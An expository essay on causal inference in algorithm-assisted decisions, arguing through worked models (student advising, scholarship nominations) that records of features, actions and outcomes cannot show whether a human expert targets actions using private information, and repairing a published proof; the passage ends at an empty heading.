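# Why data on decisions and outcomes cannot show that a human expert targets actions well

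## The question and the causal language it needs

In algorithm-assisted decision making, software scores or flags cases and a person decides what to do about each one. At many universities, for example, a program uses administrative records to flag students at risk of failing or dropping out, and an adviser then meets each student and chooses a response. The adviser may learn things in conversation that aren't in any record. A university that wants to know whether its advisers use this knowledge well will naturally turn to the data it already has on each student: the information the software used, what the adviser did, and how the student fared.

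In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) describe a case from Georgia State University. A student tells an adviser that a medical condition prevents them from walking long distances. The adviser works out a schedule with classrooms close together that still suits the student's academic interests, and the student ends the semester with a high grade average.

Most people would give the adviser some credit. But the college's files hold only the student's earlier grades and test scores, a log entry showing that the adviser recommended a schedule, and the good marks that followed. Several explanations fit that row of data. Perhaps the nearby classrooms made the difference. Perhaps the student would have done just as well while crossing the campus four times a day, or the adviser recommends much the same schedule to everybody. Students who confide in an adviser may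 also tend to finish their coursework. One row cannot separate these explanations, and collecting ten thousand rows would not solve the problem.

X stands for the recorded features of a case, which are all the information about it available to the algorithm. A is the action, 1 if the adviser arranges nearby classrooms and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, 1 for a good term and 0 for a bad one. U is private information that is relevant to the outcome and that the adviser may know, but that is not in the data. In this example, U is the student's trouble with walking.

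### Models, interventions and potential outcomes

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that produce each variable from its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. Here is a small one for the advising case, with invented numbers and with X left out. One student in five has trouble walking (U = 1). The adviser happens to hear about it from half of those students, and arranges nearby classrooms for exactly that half. A student has a good term unless he or she has trouble walking and gets no help. In symbols:

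U := ε_U, A := min(U, ε_A), Y := max(1 − U, A)

The noise terms ε_U and ε_A are independent, and equal 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.5. Among 100 students the equations give, on average:

| Students | U | A | Y | Y(1) | Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The college sees only the columns for A and Y in this table. The observational distribution is the joint distribution of X, A and Y when nobody interferes with the decisions. Here, all ten students who got help did well, as did 80 of the 90 who got none (89 per cent). In the records, then, students who got help did better by 11 percentage points.

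The equations also give the results of interventions, which a table of correlations does not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that intervening on A means replacing the equation for A with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. Setting the action to 1, whatever the adviser would have chosen, is usually written do(A = 1). Under do(A = 0) nobody gets nearby classrooms, all twenty students with trouble walking have a bad term, and 80 per cent of students do well. Under do(A = 1) everyone does well. The effect of acting is therefore 20 percentage points, nearly double the difference in the records. The records understate it because the adviser has already helped half of the students who would otherwise have done badly, which leaves fewer of them in the group without help. These results assume that the equation for Y stays the same when somebody else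 sets A. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail, for instance when a treatment changes how patients behave.

The last two columns of the table show the same contrast for each student as a pair of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome the student would have if the adviser acted, and Y(0) is the outcome if the adviser did not. For a student with trouble walking, Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0, while for any other student both are 1. The records contain only one of the two for each student, Y(1) for those who got help and Y(0) for the rest. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) also uses.

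We can get around this problem by using averages if, among cases with the same X, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. Wang and colleagues list this condition as "no unmeasured confounding". When it holds, we can compare cases with and without the action at each value of X and average the differences. It fails in the advising model because trouble walking affects both Y(0) and the adviser's choice. More generally, an adviser who does the job well by acting on private information about who needs help will usually violate the condition.

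### The assumed graph

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the model's equation for the second, and it leaves out the numbers. The model above therefore has arrows from U to A, from U to Y and from A to Y. The graph that Schechtman and colleagues assume adds the recorded features, X. In it, X and U may each affect both A and Y, and A may affect Y. A particular model may lack any of these arrows. If an adviser follows the software exactly, there is no arrow from U to A, and if the advice does not affect the outcome, there is none from A to Y. No arrow runs from Y to A, because the outcome comes a term later. The noise terms are independent, so any common cause of action and outcome must be part of X or U.

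U is missing from the data almost by definition. If the college had a field for mobility problems and the software read it, the trouble with walking would belong to X. Schechtman and colleagues add that organisations rarely collect the private knowledge behind people's decisions, and that it is unclear how they could do so systematically. An adviser does not know before the meeting which detail will matter.

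D-separation is a rule for reading off a graph which variables must be independent in the data. Association travels along open paths. A path through a middle variable M is open if it forms a chain (P → M → Q) or a fork (P ← M → Q), and conditioning on M, which means comparing only cases with the same value of M, closes it. If two arrows meet at M (P → M ← Q), the path is closed, and conditioning on M or on an effect of M opens it. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed. They are then independent by the Markov condition, which says that each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes are fixed.

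In the assumed graph, three paths connect A and Y: the arrow from A to Y, the fork through X and the fork through U. Conditioning on X closes the fork through X, but the fork through U stays open because U is not in the data. Any remaining association between action and outcome among students with identical records may therefore come from the action's effect, from U, or from both.

A further assumption, causal minimality, is that each direct cause makes some difference to its effect when the other direct causes are held fixed. The stronger assumption of faithfulness is that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, so effects never cancel exactly.

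An example from *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), with the letters changed, satisfies minimality but not faithfulness. Two fair coins set A and U, and Y is 1 when the coins match and 0 otherwise. Both arrows into Y are needed, since for a given U the action determines the outcome, so minimality holds. But acting helps when U = 1 and harms equally when U = 0, so each of the four combinations of A and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Faithfulness fails because the data show no association between A and Y despite the arrow between them.

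Schechtman and colleagues assume minimality throughout and faithfulness for one result, about what a test of association can reveal. They consider exact cancellation quite rare. Wang and colleagues report the standard argument for this view, which is that the unfaithful distributions for a given graph have measure zero, so a distribution drawn at random will almost surely be faithful. But faithful distributions can be arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, and *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that this causes trouble in practice. Associations estimated from a finite sample contain error, so an association near zero may be impossible to distinguish from one that is exactly zero.

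### When data can settle a causal question

Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they give the same observational distribution over the recorded variables. The definition in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) includes this restriction to recorded variables, so two models can differ completely in U and still be equivalent for X, A and Y. A causal quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Equivalently, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, require that any two models in the permitted class with the same observed distribution also give the same value for the quantity.

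It is hard to prove from this definition alone that a quantity is identified, because the claim covers every pair of models in the class. To show that the data do not determine the answer, it is enough to find two models that produce the same data but give different answers. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) states this as a lemma.

The coin example gives such a pair. In the first model, Y is 1 when A and U match, and in the second, Y is a separate fair coin with no link to A. In both models, each combination of A and Y occurs in a quarter of cases. Yet the action makes a difference to the outcome in every case in the first model and in none in the second. If both models are possible, no method of analysis can determine from records of A and Y how often the action makes a difference. Even a randomised trial would fail here, because half the outcomes are good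 under do(A = 1) and under do(A = 0) in both models. The 2025 proof by Schechtman and colleagues has this form, with two models that differ in whether the human targets the action expertly.

An opponent can rule out one of the two models, the one with the matching coins, by assuming that the action never harms anybody. Bynum and colleagues note that many quantities that are unidentifiable in general become identifiable under assumptions of this sort, such as linearity or monotonicity. Making such assumptions is legitimate, and much applied causal research depends on it, but they have to come from somewhere other than the data, which fit both models equally well. Ibeling and Icard prove a general result in this direction: assumptions strong enough to support causal inferences cannot, in principle, be verified statistically.

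### Why a larger sample does not help

Having too little data is a different problem from identification. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two in 1949, in a passage that Manski (2026) quotes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can fully reveal, and asked what would still be unknown. Anything still unknown is a problem of identification.

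The advising model illustrates the difference. With 90 students in the group without help, the figure of 89 per cent has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and with 9,000 the standard error falls to a third of a point. More data therefore makes the estimated advantage of 11 points more precise, but the true effect in the model is 20. No calculation from the records can recover the 20, because a college where the true effect is 11 points could produce exactly the same records. In that college, nobody has trouble walking, advisers assign nearby classrooms by lottery to one student in ten, and eight in nine of the others do well anyway.

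*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states this as a proposition about estimators. No estimate can be within 4 points of both 11 and 20. Both colleges generate data from the same distribution, so an estimate's chance of landing that close to 11 is the same at either college, and so is its chance of landing that close to 20. These two chances cannot add up to more than one, so in at least one college the estimate misses by 4 points or more at least half the time, whatever the sample size. The proposition holds regardless of computing power, AI capability or the amount of data from the same source.

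Manski makes the point with surveys in which some people's outcomes are missing. A bigger survey collects more answers but also has more missing outcomes. Likewise, the record of each student added to the college's files lacks U and one of the two potential outcomes. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) give the example of a classroom where the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. No number of such records would justify telling a struggling student to work less. They argue that interpreting the pattern correctly requires either an expert's knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention.

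## What counts as an expertly targeted action

The adviser who arranged nearby classrooms seems to have used private information well. Schechtman and colleagues define what this means with three causal conditions. The definition applies to a single case, with recorded features x and private information u, in which the human chose to act (A = 1). To keep the formulas simple, they let U take only the values 0 and 1, like the action.

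The action must be effective, which means that it makes a good outcome more likely in cases like this one:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), X = x, U = u) > P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), X = x, U = u)

It must be targeted, which means that the private information made the human more likely to act:

P(A = 1 | do(U = u), X = x) > P(A = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), X = x)

And it must be heterogeneous, which means that acting helps more given u than it would have helped had the private information been the opposite:

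P(Y = 1 | do(U = u, A = 1), X = x) − P(Y = 1 | do(U = u, A = 0), X = x) > P(Y = 1 | do(U = 1 − u, A = 1), X = x) − P(Y = 1 | do(U = 1 − u, A = 0), X = x)

An action that meets all three conditions is expertly targeted.

Let e(u) be the probability that the human acts when the private information is u, and let τ(u) be the effect of acting in that case, which is the left side of the first formula minus its right side. In the assumed graph, X, U and A are the only direct causes of Y, so the outcome has the same probabilities whether U is set to u or only observed to be u. The differences in the last formula are therefore τ(u) and τ(1 − u), and the definition requires τ(u) > 0, e(u) > e(1 − u) and τ(u) > τ(1 − u).

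None of these three conditions follows from the other two. Each row of the following table gives an action, taken when U = 1, that fails exactly one condition.

| Failed condition | e(1) | e(0) | τ(1) | τ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Targeted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Heterogeneous | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An action could fail only on effectiveness if, for example, a timetable with nearby classrooms forces students into courses they aren't ready for. It lowers everyone's chance of a good term, but by less for students who have trouble walking. An adviser who gives it only to those students chooses the right recipients, but even they would do better without it. In the targeting row, an adviser assigns the timetable by coin toss, so students who have trouble walking get its benefit only by chance. In the last row, the timetable helps every student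 equally, perhaps because less walking leaves more time for study. The adviser's knowledge then affects who benefits but doesn't increase the total benefit.

Schechtman and colleagues illustrate a failure of heterogeneity with a course in which every student gets an A+. But the formula compares gains, not grades, so the course fails the condition only if the students would also have done as well as each other without it. In the advising model with 100 students, everybody does well with nearby classrooms, yet the condition holds because the gain is 1 for a student with trouble walking and 0 for the others.

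The definition requires very little of the adviser's reasoning. Schechtman and colleagues do not assume a rational decision-maker who maximises some utility. An adviser who arranges nearby classrooms for any student who arrives out of breath could qualify without learning about a medical condition, as long as trouble walking makes students arrive out of breath.

### How to describe the action

Whether an action qualifies can depend on how it is described. Schechtman and colleagues give the example of "recommending a schedule". If advisers recommend a schedule to every student, e(1) and e(0) both equal 1 and the action is not targeted, even if each schedule reflects something the student said in the meeting. If A is instead defined as recommending a schedule with classrooms close together, the same conduct may qualify. Analysts often cannot choose the description because the records fix the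 categories. Advisers at Georgia State logged their advice under twenty headings, including "Advised about recommended schedule".

A description can also be too specific. If A stands for one exact timetable, hardly any two students receive the same action, and no realistic amount of data would show how often advisers choose it for different values of U.

With more than two possible actions, we also have to say what the chosen action should be better than. Suppose a student would have a good term with probability 0.8 given nearby classrooms, 0.9 given a referral to disability services and 0.4 given no help. Arranging nearby classrooms is better than doing nothing and worse than the referral. Schechtman and colleagues suggest giving each alternative b a weight w_b, with the weights adding up to 1, and comparing the chosen action a with the weighted average of the alternatives:

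P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), X = x, U = u) > Σ w_b · P(Y = 1 | do(A = b), X = x, U = u)

With equal weights, the alternatives average 0.65, so nearby classrooms count as effective. They no longer count as effective once the referral has a weight of 0.8 or more. Private information with more than two values needs its own weights. Schechtman and colleagues call setting these weights "a normative choice with multiple defensible answers". Data cannot settle it, because the right weights depend on what a university wants to know. A university will put most of the weight on "no help" if it wants to know whether advising beats no advising, but not if it wants to know whether advisers pick the right service.

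### The targeting model

Here is a model in which the human does target expertly. It has no recorded features, or equivalently it describes cases that all look the same to the algorithm. U is 1 in half of all cases. The human acts with probability 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.2 when U = 0. When U = 1, the probability of a good outcome is 0.8 with the action and 0.4 without it. When U = 0, it is 0.4 with the action and 0.6 without it. This is the targeting model. Among 100 cases it gives, on average:

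| U | A | Cases | Good outcomes | Good outcomes under the opposite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 16 |

An action in a case with U = 1 is effective, because 0.8 is more than 0.4. It is targeted, because the human acts with probability 0.8 in such cases and 0.2 in the others. It is heterogeneous, because the effect is 0.4 when U = 1 and −0.2 when U = 0. So 40 of the 50 actions are expertly targeted. The other ten, in cases with U = 0, meet none of the conditions.

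Even among the 40, on average 16 cases would have gone well without the action. The conditions compare probabilities for a kind of case and don't identify the individuals whom the action rescued. They also leave out the 40 cases in which the human rightly did nothing. We can assess those by treating holding back as the action. Its effect is then 0.2 when U = 0 and −0.4 when U = 1, and the human chooses it more often when U = 0, so holding back in those cases also meets all three conditions.

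Under the human's decisions, 64 per cent of cases end well. The figure would be 60 per cent if the human always acted, 50 per cent if the human never acted, and 70 per cent if someone who knew U in every case acted exactly when U = 1. The records don't include U. They show only that 36 of the 50 cases with the action and 28 of the 50 without it ended well. Models with no expert targeting can reproduce these figures exactly.

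### Measuring how much the targeting adds

Under the definition, each action either is expertly targeted or isn't. An organisation deciding whether to rely on human discretion will also want to know how much that discretion helps, which depends on what we compare the human with.

One comparison is with a lottery. The targeting gain is the human's average outcome minus that of acting equally often, within each value of X, but at random. Write Δ for Y(1) − Y(0), the effect of acting in an individual case. The observed outcome is Y(0) when the human does not act and Y(0) + Δ when the human does, so Y = Y(0) + A·Δ. Among cases with features x, the human's average outcome is therefore

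E(Y(0) | x) + E(A·Δ | x).

A lottery that acts at the same rate has nothing to do with Δ, so its average outcome is

E(Y(0) | x) + E(A | x) · E(Δ | x).

Subtracting the lottery's average outcome from the human's leaves E(A·Δ | x) − E(A | x) · E(Δ | x), which is the covariance of A and Δ among cases with features x. The targeting gain is this covariance, Cov(A, Y(1) − Y(0)) within X, averaged over X if X takes several values. In the targeting model, E(A·Δ) is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14, and E(A) · E(Δ) is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The gain is 0.09, so the human achieves good outcomes in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent from acting at random in half the cases.

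When U is binary, the covariance factors, because A and Δ are independent once X and U are fixed:

targeting gain at x = P(U = 1 | x) · P(U = 0 | x) · (e(1) − e(0)) · (τ(1) − τ(0))

In the targeting model this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, again 0.09. An expertly targeted action requires the last two brackets to have the same sign, so the gain is positive wherever such an action can occur and U varies. But a positive gain does not make an action expertly targeted, because the action may not be effective. If U is 1 half the time, the harmful timetable in the first row of the earlier table has a targeting gain of 0.03, although the adviser's students would do 7 percentage points better if the adviser never used it.

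Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, use a closely related measure, the population average prescriptive effect, to judge rules that assign treatment from recorded characteristics. It is the average outcome under the rule minus the average outcome when the same proportion of people are treated at random. They hold the proportion fixed because a rule that treats 80 per cent of people can have a higher average outcome than one that treats 20 per cent, yet do worse than treating a random 80 per cent. The targeting gain makes the same comparison for a human instead of a rule, within each value of X. An adviser who follows the software exactly therefore has a targeting gain of zero, however good the software is.

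The human can also be compared with the best features-only rule, where a features-only rule is any policy that chooses the action from X alone. Among cases with the same features, the average outcome changes linearly with the share of cases in which the rule acts, so the best rule either always acts or never does. In the targeting model it always acts and achieves 0.60, which is 0.04 less than the human achieves. This difference is the relevant figure for anyone considering replacing the human with a rule. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) starts from the concern that people may successfully tailor their decisions to characteristics missing from the dataset, and constructs a sequential decision rule guaranteed to outperform the human decision-makers.

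The advantage can never exceed the targeting gain, because a lottery is itself a features-only rule. If the action helps on average at x, the two are related by

advantage at x = targeting gain at x − (1 − P(A = 1 | x)) · E(Δ | x).

The last term is what the human gives up by not acting every time, which in the targeting model is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. (If the action harms on average, the human instead loses P(A = 1 | x) times the size of the average harm.)

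An expert who meets the definition can still do worse than a simple rule. If the human in the targeting model instead acts with probability 0.6 when U = 1 and 0.4 when U = 0, every inequality in the definition still holds, because none of them requires a minimum difference. But the targeting gain falls to 0.03 and the average outcome to 0.58, which is worse than always acting. When the two probabilities add up to 1, as they do here, the human does better than that rule only by acting in more than two thirds of the cases with U = 1 and fewer than one third of the cases with U = 0.

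The advising model with 100 students is a starker case. Every student who received nearby classrooms needed them, and the targeting gain is 0.08. Yet 90 per cent of students do well under the adviser, and all of them would if everybody got nearby classrooms. When an action harms no one and costs nothing, no targeting rule can do better than giving it to everyone. Imai and Li make a similar observation about treatments that help a few people and harm none, and it is one of their reasons for considering budgets. Suppose that nearby classrooms cost c per student, in units of one good term. The adviser then achieves 0.9 − 0.1c, and helping everyone achieves 1 − c. The adviser therefore does better than helping everyone if c is above one ninth, and better than helping nobody if c is below 1.

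Discretion can also fail outright. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation in bail decisions. They needed quasi-experimental tools to find that 90 per cent of the judges underperform the algorithm when they override it, and that most make overrides no better than random ones. They measured the accuracy of decisions, so the result does not translate directly into the two measures used here, but it roughly corresponds to a targeting gain near zero and a negative advantage.

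### Selection on gains

Economists have studied a version of this question since 1951, when Roy proposed a model of earnings in which people sort themselves into sectors according to their skills. In *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model*, Mourifié, Henry and Méango (2017) reduce the model to the single assumption that perfectly informed people choose whichever option gives them the better outcome, and may choose either if the outcomes are equal. They apply it to the choice between a science or engineering degree and another degree, where one of the outcomes is having a permanent job.

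This Roy model assumes perfect targeting, which in the terms used here means that A = 1 whenever Δ = 1 and A = 0 whenever Δ = −1. Mourifié and colleagues show that this assumption cannot be tested unless the data include variables that affect success under one option only. For instance, the records of the targeting model are compatible with a human who never errs. The 36 bad outcomes in every 100 cases would then be ones that no choice could have prevented.

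The generalised Roy model allows for mistakes and for motives other than the outcome. *From LATE to MTE* (Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, 2016) describes it using the average effect of treatment on everybody, on those who take the treatment, and on those who do not. The three averages are equal if people do not know their individual gains or do not act on them. Selection on unobserved gains means that, among people with the same recorded features, the average effect is larger for those who take the treatment than for those who do not. In the targeting model, the average effect is 0.28 in cases where the human acts and −0.08 in the others, against 0.10 overall. *Efficient semiparametric estimation of marginal treatment effects with genetic instrumental variables* (2026) uses the term "average selection on gains" for the difference between the treated and the untreated, here 0.36. Multiplying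 that difference by P(A = 1) · P(A = 0), or 0.25, gives the targeting gain of 0.09. Selection on unobserved gains is therefore the targeting gain on another scale, and both can be positive when the treatment harms everybody.

To measure it, economists generally need an instrument, a variable that shifts the choice without otherwise affecting the outcome. For college attendance, a common one is distance to the nearest college. Cornelissen and colleagues list the assumptions that, among people with the same recorded features, the instrument is as good as randomly assigned and affects the outcome only through the choice. It must also change some people's choices, and push all of those people in the same direction, so that a nearby college never discourages anyone from attending. With a continuous instrument, researchers can then estimate marginal treatment effects, the effects on people indifferent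 between taking and not taking the treatment, at each level of unobserved resistance to it. If these effects fall as resistance rises, the people least resistant to the treatment gain the most from it. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) points out that the selection model behind such estimates already includes the same-direction assumption.

Estimates of selection on gains can change with the model's assumptions. *Marginal treatment effects in the absence of instrumental variables* (2024) examines Head Start, the American preschool programme. When the model assumes that the effect either only rises or only falls as resistance increases, the estimates show selection on gains for later wages but the reverse for educational attainment. A more flexible model shows weak selection on gains for both outcomes.

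Selection can also favor people who benefit less. Dustmann, Cornelissen and colleagues, in *Who Benefits from Universal Child Care?*, used a staggered expansion of child care across German municipalities and found that children with lower gains were more likely to attend, based on both observed and unobserved characteristics. The targeting gain there is negative, and a lottery for the same number of places would have done more good.

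### Predictive and prognostic expertise

A different account comes from machine learning. Hüyük, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Expertise*, measure how much of the variation in a person's actions reflects variation in the potential outcomes. They use entropy, written H, which is a measure of unpredictability. For a yes-or-no action it is 1 when both choices are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. Their two measures are

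predictive expertise = 1 − H(A | Y(1) − Y(0)) / H(A)

prognostic expertise = 1 − H(A | Y(0), Y(1)) / H(A).

A doctor who prescribes whatever will help a patient most has predictive expertise, because the effect of treatment explains the prescriptions. A teacher who gives extra attention to the weakest students has prognostic expertise, because the choice depends on how students would do without the extra attention and perhaps not on how much the attention helps. Predictive expertise implies prognostic expertise, because the effect is a function of the two potential outcomes, but the converse does not hold. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) draws the same contrast when it compares two ways of choosing which students to remind to renew their financial aid, by the estimated effect of the reminder or by the predicted chance that a student files without it.

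Hüyük and colleagues distinguish expertise from good results. In their example, the effect of treatment is the sum of two features, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. A cautious decision-maker treats only when the effect is 2, the maximum. A misinformed one replaces one of the features with an irrelevant variable and treats when the resulting sum is positive. They write that the misinformed policy achieves the better average outcome, but with these numbers the two policies tie at 2/9, half the best attainable average. Their predictive expertise still differs greatly, at 1 for the cautious policy and about 0.16 for the misinformed one.

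These measures don't distinguish between acting when it helps and acting when it harms. Somebody who acts exactly when acting does harm has a predictive expertise of 1, because the effect explains every choice. Schechtman and colleagues' definition excludes such a person by requiring the action to be effective. The entropy measures also don't treat private information differently from the features, so a rule that uses only the features can get the maximum score.

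Hüyük and colleagues call both quantities "oracle measures" because computing them directly requires both potential outcomes for the same person. They estimate these measures by filling in predicted outcomes. Most of the methods they tried performed well in tests on simulated outcomes, where the true values were known. The estimates need overlap, meaning that each action has some chance of occurring at every value of X. Expertise reduces overlap, since a perfect expert, as they define one, always takes the same action for the same features. Their set-up also assumes no unmeasured confounding, which excludes an adviser who acts on something a student confides that is not in the data.

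## The proof: two models that produce the same data

Whether an action is expertly targeted depends on e(u) and τ(u), and both involve private information that organisations do not record. Schechtman and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.1 that, without further assumptions, expertly targeted action is "impossible to detect from facts about the observational distribution" of X, A and Y alone. This needs proof because missing information does not always prevent causal inference. Economists with a good instrument, for example, can estimate causal effects without seeing every common cause.

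The proof is in an appendix to the full paper of May 2025, and a few of its steps need repair. In November 2025, Schechtman and colleagues published a one-page abstract, without the proof, at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms.

An expertly targeted action A must affect the outcome Y and share a cause, U, with it. Either of these alone can produce an association in the data. Schechtman and colleagues therefore build two models, one with a direct effect and a shared cause and the other with only a direct effect, and choose the noise so that both give the same joint distribution of A and Y.

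### The two models

Both models leave out X, and both depend on a number p strictly between 0 and 1. Model M1 is

U := ε_U, A := max(U, ε_A), Y := min(A, max(U, ε_Y))

where each of the three independent noise terms equals 1 with probability p. The human always acts when U = 1 and acts with probability p when U = 0. The outcome is good only if the human acts and, in addition, either U or ε_Y is 1.

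Model M2 has no private information:

A := ε_A, Y := min(A, ε_Y)

Here ε_A equals 1 with probability 2p − p², and ε_Y equals 1 with probability (1 + p − p²)/(2 − p).

The proof includes no example, but a scholarship fits it well. Suppose a student can win the scholarship (Y = 1) only if an adviser nominates them (A = 1), and U = 1 means the student has told the adviser something that would make a nomination especially strong. Set p = 1/2 and take 24 students. In M1, twelve students have a strong case. The adviser nominates all twelve and tosses a coin for each of the others, which adds six nominees on average. All twelve strong candidates win, as do three of the other six nominees. In M2, the adviser nominates students at random, 18 on average, and each nominee wins with probability 5/6, which gives 15 winners, as in M1.

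So in both models 18 students receive nominations and 15 of them win. The full table, for any p, is:

| A | Y | Probability | At p = 1/2 | Students out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 1/4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p)² | 1/8 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | p + p² − p³ | 5/8 | 15 |

These entries follow from M1, where the human holds back only if U and ε_A are both 0. This has probability (1 − p)², and the outcome is then bad. An action fails only if U = 0, ε_A = 1 and ε_Y = 0, which has probability p(1 − p)². The remaining probability is that of a successful action.

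M2's probabilities are taken from M1's data. In M1, the human acts with probability 2p − p², and a fraction (1 + p − p²)/(2 − p) of those actions succeed. In M2, the human acts at random with the first probability, and the action succeeds with the second probability for everyone. Neither model produces a good outcome without the action, so if these two numbers match, the whole table matches.

### Which model meets the definition

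When U = 1 in M1, the equation for Y gives min(1, max(1, ε_Y)) = 1 under do(A = 1) and 0 under do(A = 0), so the effect τ(1) is 1. When U = 0, acting succeeds only if ε_Y = 1, so τ(0) = p. The human acts with probability e(1) = 1 when U = 1 and e(0) = p when U = 0.

Because p is less than 1, the action meets all three conditions. It is effective (1 > 0), targeted (1 > p) and heterogeneous (1 > p). At p = 1/2, twelve of the 18 nominations are expertly targeted. The other six also help, raising a student's chance of winning from 0 to 1/2, but they fail the targeting condition because the value of U made the adviser less likely to nominate those students. They also fail the heterogeneity condition.

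The action in M2 is also effective, because it raises the chance of a good outcome from 0 to 5/6. But M2 contains no private information that the adviser could act on or that the effect could depend on, so by the definition no action in M2 can be targeted or heterogeneous. Someone who sees only the table therefore cannot tell whether two thirds of the nominations are expertly targeted or none are.

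The two models also differ in the average effect of acting, which is 3/4 in M1 and 5/6 in M2. If the adviser nominated all 24 students, 18 would win in M1 and 20 in M2, and with no nominations nobody would win in either. The effect is lower in M1 because the adviser has already nominated every strong candidate. Nominating the remaining six students would add three winners in M1, but five in M2, where those six are as strong as the rest. For general p, the average effects differ by (1 − p)³/(2 − p), which is never zero in the permitted range.

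The targeting gain also differs. In M1, a lottery that nominated 18 of the 24 students would produce 13.5 winners on average, while the adviser produces 15, so the gain is 1.5/24, or 1/16. In M2, the adviser nominates by lottery, so the gain is zero.

### Checking minimality

Schechtman and colleagues assume that causal models are minimal. A model is minimal if each direct cause matters given the others, as in *Shaking the causal tree* (2022). M1 and M2 must both meet this criterion, because otherwise an opponent could accept the assumption, discard one of the models and keep the question open.

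For M1, the appendix checks the two arrows into Y. Among nominated students, all those with a strong case win but only half of the others do, so U makes a difference to Y given A. Among students without a strong case, half of the nominees win and none of the others do, so A makes a difference to Y given U. The appendix does not check the arrow from U to A here, but its later calculation for the targeting condition confirms it, because the probability of acting is 1 when U = 1 and p when U = 0.

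A variable with a single direct cause violates minimality if that cause makes no difference to it. M2 is minimal, since five sixths of nominees win and no other student does. The appendix calls M2 minimal "vacuously" because each variable has at most one direct cause, but that alone does not rule out a violation.

### A conditional probability that does not exist

The part of the proof that deals with effectiveness contains a more serious slip. To find the outcome under do(A = 0) when U = 1, Schechtman and colleagues replace the intervention with an observation and compute P(Y = 1 | A = 0, U = 1). They rely on the rule that setting a variable's direct causes to certain values gives the same probabilities as observing them at those values. But the human in M1 always acts when U = 1, so the combination A = 0 and U = 1 has probability zero, and the conditional probability is 0/0. In the heterogeneity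 calculation, they write the same term as 0/p, but the denominator should be zero.

The conclusion still holds because the intervention does not require such an observation. A structural causal model defines the result of every intervention, including one that sets a variable to a value it never takes on its own. Under do(A = 0), the equation for Y becomes min(0, max(U, ε_Y)), which is 0 whatever the value of U. The two lines of the proof therefore reach the correct results, but their justification is wrong.

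For anyone working with data, though, the missing combination would matter. Consider a variant of M1 in which the scholarship committee finds the strongest students by itself, so that they win with or without a nomination:

Y := max(U, min(A, ε_Y))

Every student has the same U, A and Y as in M1, so the twelve strong candidates are still nominated and win. In this variant, however, they would also have won without a nomination. Their nominations are therefore neither effective nor heterogeneous, although the adviser still chooses them because of private information. Even a college that recorded U could not tell this variant from M1, because its data would include no strong candidate without a nomination.

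In the variant, the adviser has private information and uses it, and the causal graph has the same arrows as M1, yet no action is expertly targeted. Removing private information from the world, as M2 does, is therefore not the only way to avoid expert targeting.

The missing combination becomes possible if we change M1 slightly so that the adviser overlooks two of the twelve strong candidates. Out of 24 students, 16 now receive nominations and 13 win. All three conditions still hold, because the adviser nominates strong candidates with probability 5/6 and others with probability 1/2, and M2 reproduces the new table if it nominates with probability 2/3 and nominees win with probability 13/16. The conditional probability in the proof now exists and equals 0, as it should. If the college recorded U, it could also tell the changed M1 from the committee variant with the same change, because the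 two overlooked students lose in M1 and win in the committee variant.

### Minimal but not faithful

*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) notes that a faithful distribution is always minimal. The converse is false, since M1's distribution is minimal but not faithful. Among the students who won, A does not vary, because the adviser nominated all of them. Among those who did not win, U does not vary, because nobody has a strong case. A and U are therefore independent within each group even though an arrow runs from U to A, which violates faithfulness.

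The independence in M1 arises because the equations leave so little to chance that some combinations of values never occur. No effects cancel in M1, whereas in the earlier example with two coins, faithfulness failed because opposite effects cancelled exactly.

Proposition 3.1 does not rely on faithfulness, so this is not an error in the proof. But a reader who accepts faithfulness for the result about tests of dependence might also apply it here, rule out M1, keep M2 and conclude that the table shows no expert targeting. That argument fails when M1 is changed so that the adviser overlooks two strong candidates, because the changed M1 is faithful. Among the eleven students who do not win in it, neither of the two with a strong case has a nomination, while three of the other nine do.

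### Adding the recorded features

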